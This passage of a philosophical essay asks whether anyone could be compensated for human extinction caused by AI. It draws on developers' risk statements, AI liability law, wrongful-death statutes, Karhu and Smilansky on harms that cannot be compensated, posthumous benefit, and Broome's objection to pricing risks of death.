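# Compensation for human extinction when no one is left to receive it

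## What compensation requires and what extinction removes

Compensation for a harm is a transfer that leaves the victim less badly off than the harm alone would have. Insurers pay it after collisions, employers for injuries at work, and states sometimes to people they imprisoned by mistake. This practice is hard to apply to human extinction, which here means the death of every living human with no later generations. The victims would be gone, and so would everyone who might pay, receive or enforce a payment.

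Compensation for extinction may still be possible. People might be paid before the event for bearing the risk. Some philosophers also believe in posthumous benefits, where events after a person's death are good for that person, and these would leave some room for compensating the dead. Past or future generations might also have their own claim to compensation.

### Why the question arises about AI

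Some people who build advanced AI systems think they could cause human extinction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times, in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, quoted Hubinger's estimate that the chance of this happening within the next decade was above 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried that systems that improve themselves could give rise to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

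Anthropic itself was more guarded the following month, when it told investors in the prospectus for its public share sale that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the conditions attached to that statement, including misuse, weaponization and a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged the same concern within its own organization, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

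These statements establish that some developers take extinction seriously as a possible outcome while they continue to build, but they don't measure how likely it is. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which called for making the reduction of that risk a global priority. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later complaints from shareholders, and thezvi observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. "Existential risk" is also broader than extinction, since many writers use it for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Hubinger did mean the death of all humans, but his figure is a personal judgement that isn't based on a record of past cases.

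### The standard of comparison

In *Non-Compensable Harms*, a philosophical article on wrongdoers' duties, Karhu measures harm and compensation against the same baseline. An act harms a person to the extent that it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if the harm had not happened, and partial compensation makes up only part of the loss.

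Let W be how well the victim's life goes without the harm, H how well it goes with the harm but no payment, and P how well it goes with both. The size of the harm is W − H. A payment compensates if P is greater than H, and compensates fully if P is at least W. If Jones breaks Smith's finger, he can probably raise P to W by paying for the medical bills, the lost wages and the pain. If he leaves Smith paralysed for life, money will still help, but P is likely to stay well below W however much he pays. Karhu calls this second kind of harm non-compensable, because the victim cannot receive full compensation. The claim about extinction is usually the stronger one that no payment after the event could raise P above H.

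How much compensation a victim is owed depends on the baseline. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, an article on Robert Nozick's theory of justice, first requires the wrongdoer to bring the victim up to where he would have been had the injustice never occurred, but later speaks of restoring the level he enjoyed before the wrong. The two baselines give nearly the same result for a finger broken in an ordinary week, but not for death. Someone who dies at thirty loses the decades she would have had, and a comparison with her condition the day before leaves out most of that loss. Compensation should therefore be measured against how the victim would otherwise have fared.

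Lawyers put the standard in terms of preference. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, told Filan that ordinary damages should in theory leave a plaintiff indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs* lets the victim decide whether a settlement is good enough. Killing is a problem for every version of the standard, because the dead victim cannot accept a settlement and, on the face of it, nothing anyone does now makes her life go better. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs* concludes that rectification is then impossible.

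### What a payment needs

Compensation requires a payer, a recipient who bears the loss and benefits from the payment, something the recipient values, and a time at which the recipient can have it. A scheme that relies on unwilling payers also needs someone to enforce the payment, although enforcement is not part of the concept of compensation, since a voluntary gift can compensate without it.

| Requirement | Broken finger | One killing | Disaster with survivors | Extinction |
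|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The injured person | Relatives, for their own losses; the dead person only if posthumous benefits exist | The injured and the bereaved; the dead as in one killing | No one alive |
| Payer | The wrongdoer or an insurer | The wrongdoer or an insurer | Perhaps bankrupt | No one alive |
| Something of value to the recipient | Treatment, wages, a sum for pain | Money for relatives; for the dead, at most the fulfilment of their wishes | Money and care for survivors | At most the fulfilment of wishes that need no survivors |
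| A time to have it | After the injury | After the death for relatives; before it for the victim | After the event for survivors | Before the event |
| Enforcement | Courts | Courts, at the request of relatives or the estate | Courts, if they still function | None afterwards |

A single killing removes the main recipient of compensation but leaves nearly everything else that compensation requires. A large disaster also makes it doubtful that the payer could cover the damages. Weil told Filan that current insurance policies tend to have a limit of around $10 billion. Using American regulators' figure of roughly $10 million per life, Filan calculated that such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. At the same rate, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the limit. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages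 of risks*, that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Weil calls harms of this sort "practically non-compensable". He includes extinction, disasters that destroy the legal system, and disasters that merely exceed what any company or insurer could pay. The grouping makes sense for a lawyer who wants to know whether a lawsuit will work, but it combines different kinds of obstacles. A government guarantee or a much larger insurance pool could in principle pay the survivors of a disaster that kills a million people. After extinction, no amount of money could compensate anyone, because no one would be left to receive it, even if an automated fund kept making transfers.

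### A test case

A hypothetical AI project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected death toll of 8 million. The 1-in-1,000 figure is illustrative, not an estimate of any real risk.

A different project might expose each of the 8 billion people to an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Expected deaths are again 8 million, and each person has the same 999-in-1,000 chance of surviving. The two projects are therefore alike ex ante, in the prospects each person faces before the event, but very different ex post, in how each person fares once the outcome is settled. The second project will almost certainly kill within 10,000 of 8 million people and leave more than 7.9 billion alive, who could support the bereaved and pursue claims against the company. The first project imposes a shared risk, which kills either everyone or no one, so it has no outcome in which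 some people are harmed and others remain to compensate them.

The same distinction applies to payments. Suppose the company gives every person a sum they would gladly accept for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Everyone is better off ex ante. If the project then kills them, each has had the use of the money for a while but lost the rest of their life, and hardly anyone would call that a good exchange. Whether the earlier improvement compensates for the later death is a separate question. The philosopher John Broome raised a closely related difficulty about putting a money value on life.

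### Who loses

The clearest losers in the test case are the 8 billion people alive when the project goes wrong. They lose the rest of their lives and may also suffer as they die. They are also the only group that anyone could pay beforehand in the ordinary way.

People who are already dead might also lose something. Many of them worked for things they expected to outlast them, such as a family line, a science or a city, and extinction would end all of these. This would be a loss to them only if events after a person's death can be good or bad for that person.

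People who will never be born are a harder case. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others also count the loss of all future lives and achievements, which may be much greater than the loss from the deaths. But a loss to the world need not be a loss to anyone in particular. If nobody ever exists to be worse off, there is no one for whom to compare P and W, and compensation may be the wrong idea for this part of the damage, however large it is.

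### Repairing a loss and deterring it

A driver who must compensate the people he hits has a reason to drive carefully, and his payment repairs some of their loss. These effects are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A fine paid to the treasury deters careless driving without compensating the victims. A charity that looks after accident victims helps them but gives drivers no reason to be careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil draws this contrast using nuclear power in the United States, where a 1957 law caps operators' liability. He argues that such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate people rather than to reduce catastrophic risk.

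Liability can deter a company even if no victim would survive, as long as the company expects to pay. The threat of a lawsuit after extinction can't create that expectation because, as Weil puts it, "There is no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction". The threat also weakens well short of extinction. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether it is ten times worse. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through extra damages when an AI system does limited harm that could have been much worse.

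### The missing-recipient argument

The case against any payment scheme can now be put in five steps.

1. To compensate for a harm is to benefit its victim.
2. After extinction there is no victim to benefit, and no one to stand in for the victims.
3. So no one can compensate for extinction.
4. A payment scheme answers for a harm only if it can compensate for it.
5. So no payment scheme answers for extinction.

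Premise 1 follows from the definition, but cases where a wrongdoer pays someone other than the victim may seem to challenge it. Karhu thinks that a killer who cannot compensate his victim has a duty to do good in the world at large, but he does not describe fulfilling that duty as compensating the dead. Premise 2 seems obvious at first, but estates, heirs and posthumous benefits raise questions about it. Karhu allows in a footnote that satisfying a dead person's interests might partly compensate for a killing. "Paying after the deaths, to survivors, estates or the dead" tests premise 1 and most of premise 2. "Whether future or past generations can be compensated" covers the rest of premise 2, which concerns who might stand in for the victims.

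Line 3 does not yet follow, because it rules out compensation at any time and premise 2 covers only the time after extinction. The argument also needs the assumption that a payment made before the harm cannot compensate for it. Three sections examine that assumption: "Whether payment for a risk compensates for the death", "How large a payment in advance would have to be", and "Counting benefits that arrive only if humanity survives", which covers what may count toward the payment.

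Whether premise 4 is true depends largely on what "answers for" means. If it means meeting the claims that victims have because of the harm, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means dealing adequately with the danger, a scheme that made extinction much less likely might qualify without paying any victims, a possibility discussed in "Charging developers when the victims cannot be paid". On either reading, premise 4 makes compensation necessary but not sufficient. Gaus, in *Does Compensation Restore Equality?*, denies that paying in full restores a rights violator's moral equality with the victim, except where the violation was justified. Someone who agrees could accept that a scheme compensates everyone and still think that the payer has more to answer for.

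Line 5 is about payment schemes and does not establish whether the project itself is wrong. People impose small risks of uncompensated death on one another every time they drive, and few conclude that all driving is wrong. Deriving a ban on the test case from line 5 would require another premise about which risks people may impose when they cannot compensate for the loss. The section "Whether a risk that cannot be compensated must be forbidden" covers that premise.

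## Paying after the deaths, to survivors, estates or the dead

### What courts award after one killing

In the United States, a claim for personal injury used to end when the injured person died. The victim's estate, which holds their property for heirs and creditors, had little or no right to pursue the claim until state legislatures changed the rule, according to AllLaw's *Survival Actions vs. Wrongful Death Claims*. Killing someone could therefore cost less than injuring them. *The Nature of the Wrongful Death Remedy*, a Legal Examiner blog post, repeats an old joke that a driver whose carriage hit someone should back up and make sure the person was dead.

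Legislatures responded with two kinds of statute. Wrongful-death statutes, many of them modelled on an English act of 1846 known as Lord Campbell's Act, let certain relatives sue for what they themselves lose through the death, such as the income the victim would have spent on them. Survival statutes preserve the victim's own claim, so the estate can collect for medical bills and for pain between the injury and the death. States combine the two differently. In Connecticut, the court in *Ladd v. Douglas Trucking Co* (1987) counted the victim's losses before death among the damages an estate can recover in a wrongful-death suit. Tennessee's highest court included the family's loss of companionship in the value of the victim's own life.

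Neither kind of claim normally covers the victim's hedonic loss, meaning the happiness she would have had in the years she lost. Posner and Sunstein (2005) point out in *Dollars and Death* that courts in most states exclude this loss and concentrate on lost income, while regulators include it and ignore the losses of dependents. In Arkansas, however, a 2001 statute lets an estate sue for "loss of life", and a 2004 ruling held that the victim need not have survived the fatal injury even briefly, according to UMSL's *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury*.

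Even in Arkansas the money goes to the estate, and from there to people who are still alive. Pressman, in a 2021 article in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that the usual exclusion may not be a mistake if damages are meant to repair losses, since the dead arguably cannot receive compensation, but that it makes killing too cheap if damages are meant to deter. McClurg's *It's a Wonderful Life* argues for hedonic damages and sets out to refute objections to them, including that the victim cannot be made whole.

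### The same claims after extinction

If the project in the test case kills all 8 billion people, wrongful-death claims fail because each victim's relatives are victims too. The exception is a slow catastrophe. If the deaths took a month, a woman whose husband died in the first week would have a claim for three weeks of grief and lost support, and money or care might help her during that time. After she died too, nobody would have a claim for her death.

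In theory, a survival action lasts longer, because the victims' claims for their suffering before death could pass to 8 billion estates. Under a statute like that of Arkansas, the estates could also claim for the loss of life itself. At the $10 million per life that Filan used, the total would be $80 quadrillion. But an estate is only a legal arrangement for holding property on behalf of someone else. New Mexico's courts have allowed awards where the victim left no relatives, so a court can value a death even when no family can receive the money. After extinction, there would be no creditor or public treasury to receive it either.

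Money often fails to compensate the bereaved, but the law's failure after extinction is a different problem. Hardly any sum would leave parents who lose a child indifferent, as the legal standard requires. Ayal, in *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, thinks that most people would value the child's life above any amount of money, which is different from being unable to compare the two. Yet a grieving parent is alive, and money for treatment or time off work can partially compensate her. A dead victim isn't there to use the money, however highly she valued it when she was alive.

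### Smilansky's paradox

Smilansky (2013), in *A Difficulty Concerning Compensation*, starts from the common view that someone who wrongfully harms another must compensate him, and must pay more for greater harm. Beyond some point, however, further harm leaves the victim so badly off that payments can do less for him, so the wrongdoer owes less. If the victim dies, the wrongdoer may owe him nothing. Smilansky calls this result "morally absurd" but thinks it is true.

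These invented figures illustrate the pattern. The first column of numbers shows the size of the harm (W − H in the earlier notation), and the second shows the most that any payment could restore to the victim.

| Wrongful harm | Size of the harm | Most that payment can restore | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken finger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate disability for a year | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Paralysis for life | 60 | 5 | 55 |
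| Killing, if nothing can benefit the dead | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The wrongdoer owes the victim 1, then 10, then 5 and finally 0, although the harm increases at every step.

An obvious response is that killers also owe something to the victim's family, and perhaps ought to submit to punishment. Karhu replies that these duties may not arise. The victim might have no family or friends, or the killer might have killed them too, and there might be no legal system. The killer would still have done something far worse than breaking a finger, and would still owe the victim less. This variant is close to human extinction, which also leaves no relatives or courts. The main difference is that the killer and the rest of humanity are still alive.

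### Karhu's answer

Smilansky reluctantly gives up the principle that a wrongdoer's obligations grow with the harm he does. Karhu keeps that principle and instead rejects the assumption that all the obligations created by a wrongful harm are owed to the victim. His argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Other things being equal, the more a person wrongfully harms someone, the stronger the obligations he acquires.
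2. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a killer who cannot compensate his victim has no duty to compensate him.
3. To keep step 1, the killer must therefore have some obligation that he does not owe to the victim.
4. Someone who wrongfully makes the world worse has an obligation to put back as much value as he removed.
5. A wrongful harm is bad for its victim and also makes the world worse overall, so it creates a duty to the victim and a separate duty to restore value to the world.
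6. Compensating the victim fulfils both duties at once. Where compensation is impossible, the second duty remains, and the wrongdoer must do good elsewhere in proportion to the uncompensated harm.

Using the table's figures, the man who paralyses someone would owe him 5, which is all that payment could restore, and would owe the world another 55. The killer would owe the world 100. Total obligations would again rise with the harm.

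The argument depends mostly on step 4. Karhu supports it with Joel Feinberg's view that people have to compensate partly to repair the damage and partly to restore a moral balance. Karhu argues that if this is the reason for paying victims, it also applies to damage to the world in general. Keeping the duty to compensate victims separate from the duty to make up for damage to the world explains why a man who breaks someone's finger can't send the money to a good cause instead. Even if the donation did more good, his victim would still have a claim against him.

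Karhu also considers whether the killer's remaining duty might be to suffer or to repent. He imagines the killer spending years as a volunteer in the Peace Corps, an American programme of service abroad, and coming to enjoy it. Few people would say that his enjoyment leaves the duty unfulfilled, so the duty does not seem to require suffering. Remorse is a poor candidate because people can't feel it at will. If the duty were to repent, a murderer incapable of remorse would have no duty at all.

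A rich murderer might get off lightly under this view, since by some estimates a few thousand pounds given to the right charity can save a life. Karhu replies that this depends on how much misery can be prevented cheaply, and that wealth also makes ordinary compensation easier to pay. This explains where the unfairness comes from but does not remove it. The argument also requires that one state of the world can be better than another overall, not just better for particular people. Philippa Foot and John Taurek denied this, and Karhu accepts that his case will not persuade anyone who agrees with them.

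### When the wrongdoer has died too

In the test case, Karhu's thesis would create an enormous duty, in proportion to 8 billion deaths, but everyone who could have it would be dead. Step 2 then counts against him. If a killer has no duty to compensate because he can't, a dead killer has no duty to improve the world for the same reason. Smilansky's paradox returns in its most extreme form, since someone who kills one person may owe years of hard work for the good of others, while someone who kills everyone, including himself, has no duties left.

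Even if someone could act on the duty, there would be few ways left to fulfil it, because no human being would remain to feed, cure or teach. Animals might survive, and Karhu is largely neutral about what has value, so the duty could perhaps include reducing their suffering. A company could set up machinery beforehand to look after wildlife if humanity died out. That would be good, but it would not benefit the people who died.

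The best reply is that the act remains just as wrong after the duty to make amends lapses. Smilansky says only that the wrongdoer is better off in one respect, because he has less left to do for his victims. The people running the project had a duty not to kill everyone, and their own deaths don't change whether they violated it. This seems right, but it concedes that a duty to make amends can't address extinction once it has happened. Any amends would then have to work without anyone left to make them, and they would compensate the victims only if the dead can benefit.

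### Whether anything can benefit the dead

Karhu's article opens with killing as an example of a harm that cannot be compensated, despite its footnote about the interests of the dead. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, quotes the passage to show how obvious many people find this. He assumes that people stop existing entirely when they die and asks whether later events can still be good or bad for them.

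Whether a payment can benefit someone who has already died depends partly on what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The dead feel neither, so nothing that happens after their deaths can benefit or harm them. A hedonist can still think that death is bad for the person who dies, because she would have had more pleasure if she had lived. Hedonism therefore supports the missing-recipient argument, since on this view extinction does its victims great harm and no later payment can raise P above H.

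Desire satisfactionism more readily allows that events after death can benefit or harm a person. On this theory, a person's life goes better when what she wants happens, whether or not she finds out. In Heathwood's example, a man called Zed wants to be cremated. If his relatives bury him, this is bad for him because it frustrates his desire. Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want or feel. These might include honour, dishonour and the fortunes of a person's children, which Aristotle thought could affect the dead. Many such lists also include knowledge as good in itself. If false belief is correspondingly bad, someone who dies believing that a certain director will win an Oscar next year has a slightly worse life if the director loses.

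People who argue that the dead can be harmed usually begin with the living. In one example, a man's friends despise him and betray him behind his back, but so carefully that he never suffers from it. Many people think this is still bad for him. Many judge Robert Nozick's experience machine similarly. This imaginary device gives people whatever experiences they want while they float in a tank, but they would rather write a real novel than merely feel that they were writing one. If things can be good or bad for people without affecting their experience, the dead's lack of experiences does not settle whether events after their deaths can benefit them.

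*Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, an article on the privacy of dead people's health data, quotes the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus's view that all good and evil lie in sensation, which death takes away. *Epicureanism and euthanasia* sets out a modern version on which death can neither harm nor benefit the person who dies. If Epicurus was right, being dead would be no loss to the victims of extinction. A compensation scheme would owe them only for their pain and fear beforehand, and might owe them nothing if they died quickly and without warning.

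Anyone who calls extinction a terrible harm that no one can compensate must reject Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. Heathwood thinks one can coherently hold that death harms its victims even though they can't be compensated. Comparing a victim's life with the one she would otherwise have had doesn't require her to exist after her death.

### The missing subject

Epicurus also gave a reason to doubt posthumous harm and benefit that doesn't depend on hedonism. While a person exists, events after her death have not happened, and once they have happened she no longer exists. Harm and benefit both seem to need someone to affect, and after her death there is nobody. Heathwood puts the underlying principle this way: an event can be bad in itself for someone at a time only if she exists at that time. The cause of a harm can still come before its victim exists. A company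 that dumps toxic waste can harm a child born two years later, because the child exists by the time she falls ill. Heathwood distinguishes four replies to the argument.

The standard reply, antemortemism, places the harm before death. If Zed wanted to be cremated and his relatives bury him instead, he was worse off while he held that wish, because it was going to be frustrated. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?* credits the reply to Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher, who distinguished the dead person as she is now, perhaps decaying in a grave, from the living person she used to be. Only the living person can have her desires satisfied or frustrated.

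Critics object that the burial would then have to change the past. Heathwood thinks this is a misunderstanding. If a smoker called Mia says that today's cigarette is her last, but smokes another five years later, the later cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last without changing the first. In the same way, a burial makes it true that Zed's desire was going to fail.

A second reply holds that the harm occurs after death and that something other than the living person suffers it. In the 1970s Feinberg suggested that the harm falls on a person's interests, which could outlast her. He later withdrew this because it treated every interest as a little person. Daniel Sperling proposed an immaterial "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé proposed that people continue after death as abstract objects. If something like this existed, extinction would not remove the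 recipient. But it is hard to see how an abstract object could be well or badly off, or why helping it would help the person who died.

The third reply is that a person can be worse off at a time when neither she nor any substitute exists. This avoids strange new entities but gives up a principle many find obvious. The fourth, atemporalism, is the view that posthumous events can be bad for someone without being bad for her at any particular time. Not all harms can be timeless in this way, since a headache is bad for a person while she has it, and limiting timeless harm to events after death looks like an exception made only to save the theory.

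Antemortemism seems to me the best of these replies for a defender of payment after extinction, because the person who benefits did exist and no new kind of recipient is needed. It would work equally well whether one person or 8 billion had died. Extinction removes the people who might act for the dead and ruins many of the things the dead wanted, but it doesn't make it harder to explain how the dead can benefit.

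### Old desires and distant ones

Antemortemism depends on the idea that satisfying a past desire is good for the person who had it. Richard Brandt raised a problem for this idea using the example of his six-year-old son, who wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to when he turns fifty, his childhood wish seems to give nobody a reason to put him on the ride. The same problem seems to apply to the dead, who no longer want anything.

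One explanation is that the boy's wish was conditional. He wanted to ride at fifty only if he still wanted to then. Zed's wish for cremation had no such condition, since he knew he wouldn't be alive to want it. But this explanation doesn't cover a boy who insists that he should ride even if he changes his mind. It still seems odd to say that he would be worse off at fifty for not riding. Perhaps desires lose their importance only when people change their minds, which the dead have not done. But if the boy lost the desire through a blow to the head, people would probably still ignore his earlier wish.

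It might also be that past desires matter but past harms no longer give anyone a reason to act. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. He hopes he had the ten hours yesterday. Heathwood warns that this defence could preserve the idea of posthumous harm but make the harm irrelevant, since all of it would lie in the past. He adds that people may be right to care less about past pain but wrong to care less about past desires. The benefit to the dead would then count for something, though perhaps not much.

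Even without these problems, a theory of well-being should not treat every satisfied wish as a benefit. Parfit described meeting a seriously ill stranger and hoping that she recovers. If she does, and he never hears of it, his life hardly seems to have gone better. He suggested counting only desires about a person's own life. A wish for cremation may then count, but a general hope that whales will flourish after humanity probably does not. Mark Overvold went further and excluded every desire for something that could happen when the person no longer exists, so his version of the theory allows no posthumous benefits.

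### What the living might owe dead victims

A debt to the dead might be owed even if paying it does not benefit them. In *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, Meyer assumes that the dead either do not exist or cannot be affected by anything the living do, but he argues that duties to them can survive their deaths. In his example, a man dying in the mountains asks his friend Barbara to promise that she will spend his fortune on a science prize. His right to have the promise kept ends when he dies, but the reasons behind it remain. She made the promise, and everyone has an interest in being able to trust such promises. So Barbara still has a duty to set up the prize.

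Meyer extends this to victims of historical injustice, who had an interest in having the reputation they deserved. The living can publicly acknowledge that these people were wronged, with a memorial or a day of remembrance, and so express that they would pay real compensation if they could. Meyer calls this symbolic compensation. He accepts that it does nothing for the well-being of the dead, so it leaves P equal to H and is not compensation as defined here. It also requires living people, and after extinction Barbara would be dead too, and nobody would be left to put up a memorial or read it. A company could build one before starting the project, but a memorial from people who are about to go ahead anyway would not express much regret.

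Ridge's *Giving the Dead Their Due* (2003) also concerns what the living owe the dead, but Stemplowska says in *Duties to the Dead* that it assumes such duties exist, and she tries to show that they do. She argues that, as a matter of justice, people should have opportunities to have their preferences fulfilled, and that many preferences concern what happens after death. If a thief steals a novelist's manuscript, returning it to the publisher removes an obstacle to her becoming a published author, even if she has since died. Fulfilling a dead victim's wishes can therefore reduce the injustice done to her, whether or not it improves her well-being.

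How much anything done after a victim's death can reduce the injustice depends on what counts as a remedy. Stemplowska considers a broader view, on which anything that improves the victim's position counts, and a narrower one, on which the remedy must address what the injustice took away. If a murdered activist had meant to give money to a forest fund, someone else can make the donation and bring about part of what she lost the chance to do. But nobody can give her back her life, which Stemplowska says is the most important loss.

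### A fund that carries out the wishes of the dead

Suppose desire satisfactionism is true and antemortemism solves the problem of the missing subject. Suppose also that the company in the test case sets up an automated fund before it starts the project. If everyone dies, machines will carry out any recorded wishes that can be fulfilled without survivors, such as planting a forest, maintaining a grave or keeping a telescope running.

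On these assumptions the fund can compensate some people. If a woman spent years raising money for a forest, extinction alone would have made her project fail, but with the fund it succeeds, so P is greater than H. Premise 2 of the missing-recipient argument, that after extinction there is no victim to benefit, is then false as it stands. Karhu, in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, distinguishes undoing a harm from offsetting it. Surgeons undo the loss of a right leg if they reattach it, but only offset the loss if they instead regrow a left leg that the patient had lost earlier. Compensation requires only offsetting, so the fund doesn't have to bring the woman back to life.

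But few wishes would survive extinction in a form that machines could fulfil. Stemplowska thinks the preferences of the dead that people are most likely to know about concern their children's welfare, their political projects and being remembered. Extinction would defeat all of these. She also notes that goals make sense only in a context, and that as the context changes it becomes harder to say what the dead would have wanted. Someone who left money for a library presumably wanted people to read the books, so a machine that maintained it after extinction would follow the donor's instructions without achieving their purpose.

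The company could reply that it would ask people in advance and carry out only the wishes they still held knowing that there might be no one left. This would deal with much of the uncertainty, but it would not make the benefits large. Karhu gives two reasons to doubt that posthumous compensation is often full. It is hard to see how anything done after a killing could make up for decades of happy life, and most of what many people want from the future requires them to be alive. A woman who wants a forest to exist usually also wants to walk in it, see her friends and find out how her daughter's exams went.

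The theory on which the fund is useful also implies that extinction is worse. If unfulfilled wishes about the future are bad for the dead, each victim loses both her remaining years and the success of almost everything she hoped would continue without her. In the units of the earlier table, suppose that losing her life costs her 100 and the failure of those hopes another 10. If the forest is worth 3 to her, the fund reduces her loss from 110 to 107. More money would not help once the fund had carried out every wish it could.

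There may be exceptions. An old conservationist with a few weeks to live might care so much about her forest that its survival makes up for the weeks she loses. Karhu claims only that such cases are uncommon, and the test case would kill billions of people who are nothing like the conservationist. A newborn would lose an entire life, and the fund could do nothing for her because she has no wishes about what happens after her death.

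## Whether payment for a risk compensates for the death

### Pricing a risk instead of a death

A company that wants to compensate the victims of extinction will mostly have to do it while they are alive. Economists can work out such payments with the compensation test, a form of the cost-benefit analysis that governments use to decide whether a road or a dam is worth building. An economist estimates each loser's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would agree to bear the loss, and the most each winner would pay for the gain. If the gains add up to more than the losses, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

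Robinson (1986), in *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life*, explains that a project passes the version of the compensation test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939 if the winners could pay the losers, even if they never do. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, regards the test as valid only when the winners do pay, and assumes that they do. The same assumption suits the test case, because a payment can compensate people only if they receive it.

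Broome considers a person who will die at once and cannot leave money to anyone. No sum would compensate him, because he could not use it, so his loss counts as an infinite cost. A project that spared millions of people great suffering would then fail the compensation test if it was certain to kill one person. Broome thinks this result is plainly wrong. He believes the economist E. J. Mishan was the first to admit the difficulty in print, in 1969.

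Mishan avoided this problem by pricing the risk of death instead of the death itself. Governments seldom know whom a project will kill, only that it will make death slightly more likely for many people. Most of them would accept a modest sum to bear that risk, and adding up these sums gives the project a finite cost.

*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) uses a simple model to show how a finite payment can compensate for a small risk of death even when no finite payment can compensate for certain death. Suppose a woman has wealth w, would certainly survive without the project, and gets nothing from her money if she dies. She judges her prospects by multiplying her wealth by her chance of living to use it. If the project adds a risk of death x, a payment C leaves her prospects unchanged when (1 − x)(w + C) = w, which gives C = xw/(1 − x). The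 table applies this formula to people with $100,000 each, with one expected death in every row.

| Added risk to each person | People exposed | Payment each would need | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | about $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $11,111 | $111,110 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Certain death | 1 | No sum is enough | No finite total |

Each person's payment rises faster than her risk because a greater risk makes her less likely to live to spend the money. On Mishan's method, a government could therefore pay much less compensation for a death by spreading the risk over more people.

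### Broome's objection

Broome argues that pricing the risk exploits people's ignorance. He imagines a government that wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. The disease is fatal without treatment, and only a government laboratory can diagnose it. If the results are due tomorrow, everyone today faces only some probability of having the disease, and the government can compensate them all for a finite amount. The closure may therefore pass the compensation test today, but it would fail tomorrow, because the people who have the disease would refuse any sum.

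In another version, a computer has already put the names in a sealed box, and the closure passes as long as nobody opens it. Officials might instead have read the names without telling the patients, who will still accept a small payment for what they believe is a small risk. The same people die in each version, but the price of their deaths depends on who has seen the names and when.

Broome also compares a project that will kill one person whose name the government knows with a project that will kill a thousand people whose names it doesn't know. Mishan's method favours the second. Some risks may also be so small that people don't distinguish them from no risk. If a one-in-ten-million risk of death is that small, a country of 50 million people could kill five of them at random and count their deaths as costing nothing.

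Mishan defended his method with the principle that each person knows his own interest best. Broome replies that people may know their interests better than anyone else does and still not know them accurately, because they don't know the future. "To know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance", he writes. The people who will die have an interest in refusing every offer, but neither they nor the government knows who they are. The government does know that someone will die and that no payment would be adequate for that person.

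Broome's central argument starts from the compensation test, which justifies a project by showing that nobody is worse off once the winners have paid. Someone who has died is worse off, whatever he accepted beforehand. Broome concludes that the ex post valuation is the one that matters. He says an ex ante valuation measures the expectations that the project creates, and is useful only when it comes close to the ex post figure. For deaths it doesn't, because the ex ante figure is finite and the ex post figure is infinite.

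Broome thinks money is a poor measure of death, but he does not claim that life is infinitely valuable. Perhaps no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, but that would be because roses are a poor measure of large losses, not because fine weather has infinite value.

Not all economists defend the ex ante figure. Marginal Revolution's *Why they might drum me out of the Economists’ Corp* (2006) discusses a woman who died after coming off a ventilator, and whether to value her treatment by what she would have paid for insurance beforehand. The post favors the value she put on treatment once she was on the ventilator, because that value reflects better information.

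### The replies

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith answered Broome in *Trying Again to Value a Life* (1979). Buchanan had argued ten years earlier, in *Cost and Choice*, that a cost exists only for the person choosing, at the time of choosing. On that view, what a victim would demand if he knew he would die is not the true cost of the project, because nobody chooses with that knowledge. Similarly, a losing lottery ticket was not necessarily a bad purchase, even though the buyer would have paid nothing for it had he known it would lose.

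The lottery comparison is a good defence of the decision to take the risk, but it doesn't answer Broome's question, which is whether the loser has received compensation. A fair and sensible bet can still leave someone poorer, and the holder of a losing ticket has received nothing for it. So if a project's only justification is that it leaves nobody worse off, showing that everyone made a sensible bet doesn't justify it.

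In *Trying to value a life*, Jones-Lee (1979) attacked Broome's assumption that people cannot leave money to anyone. In *Murdering Statistical Lives*, Linnerooth (1982) quotes Jones-Lee's reply that money is not worthless to a dying man who cares about his dependents and can provide for them. She accepts this but thinks it makes only a difference of degree, since many people believe their families need them more than their money. In a book ten years after his paper, Jones-Lee conceded that valuing risks by people's own preferences can make government decisions inconsistent. He still preferred this approach because he thought public decisions in a democracy should reflect what the public wants.

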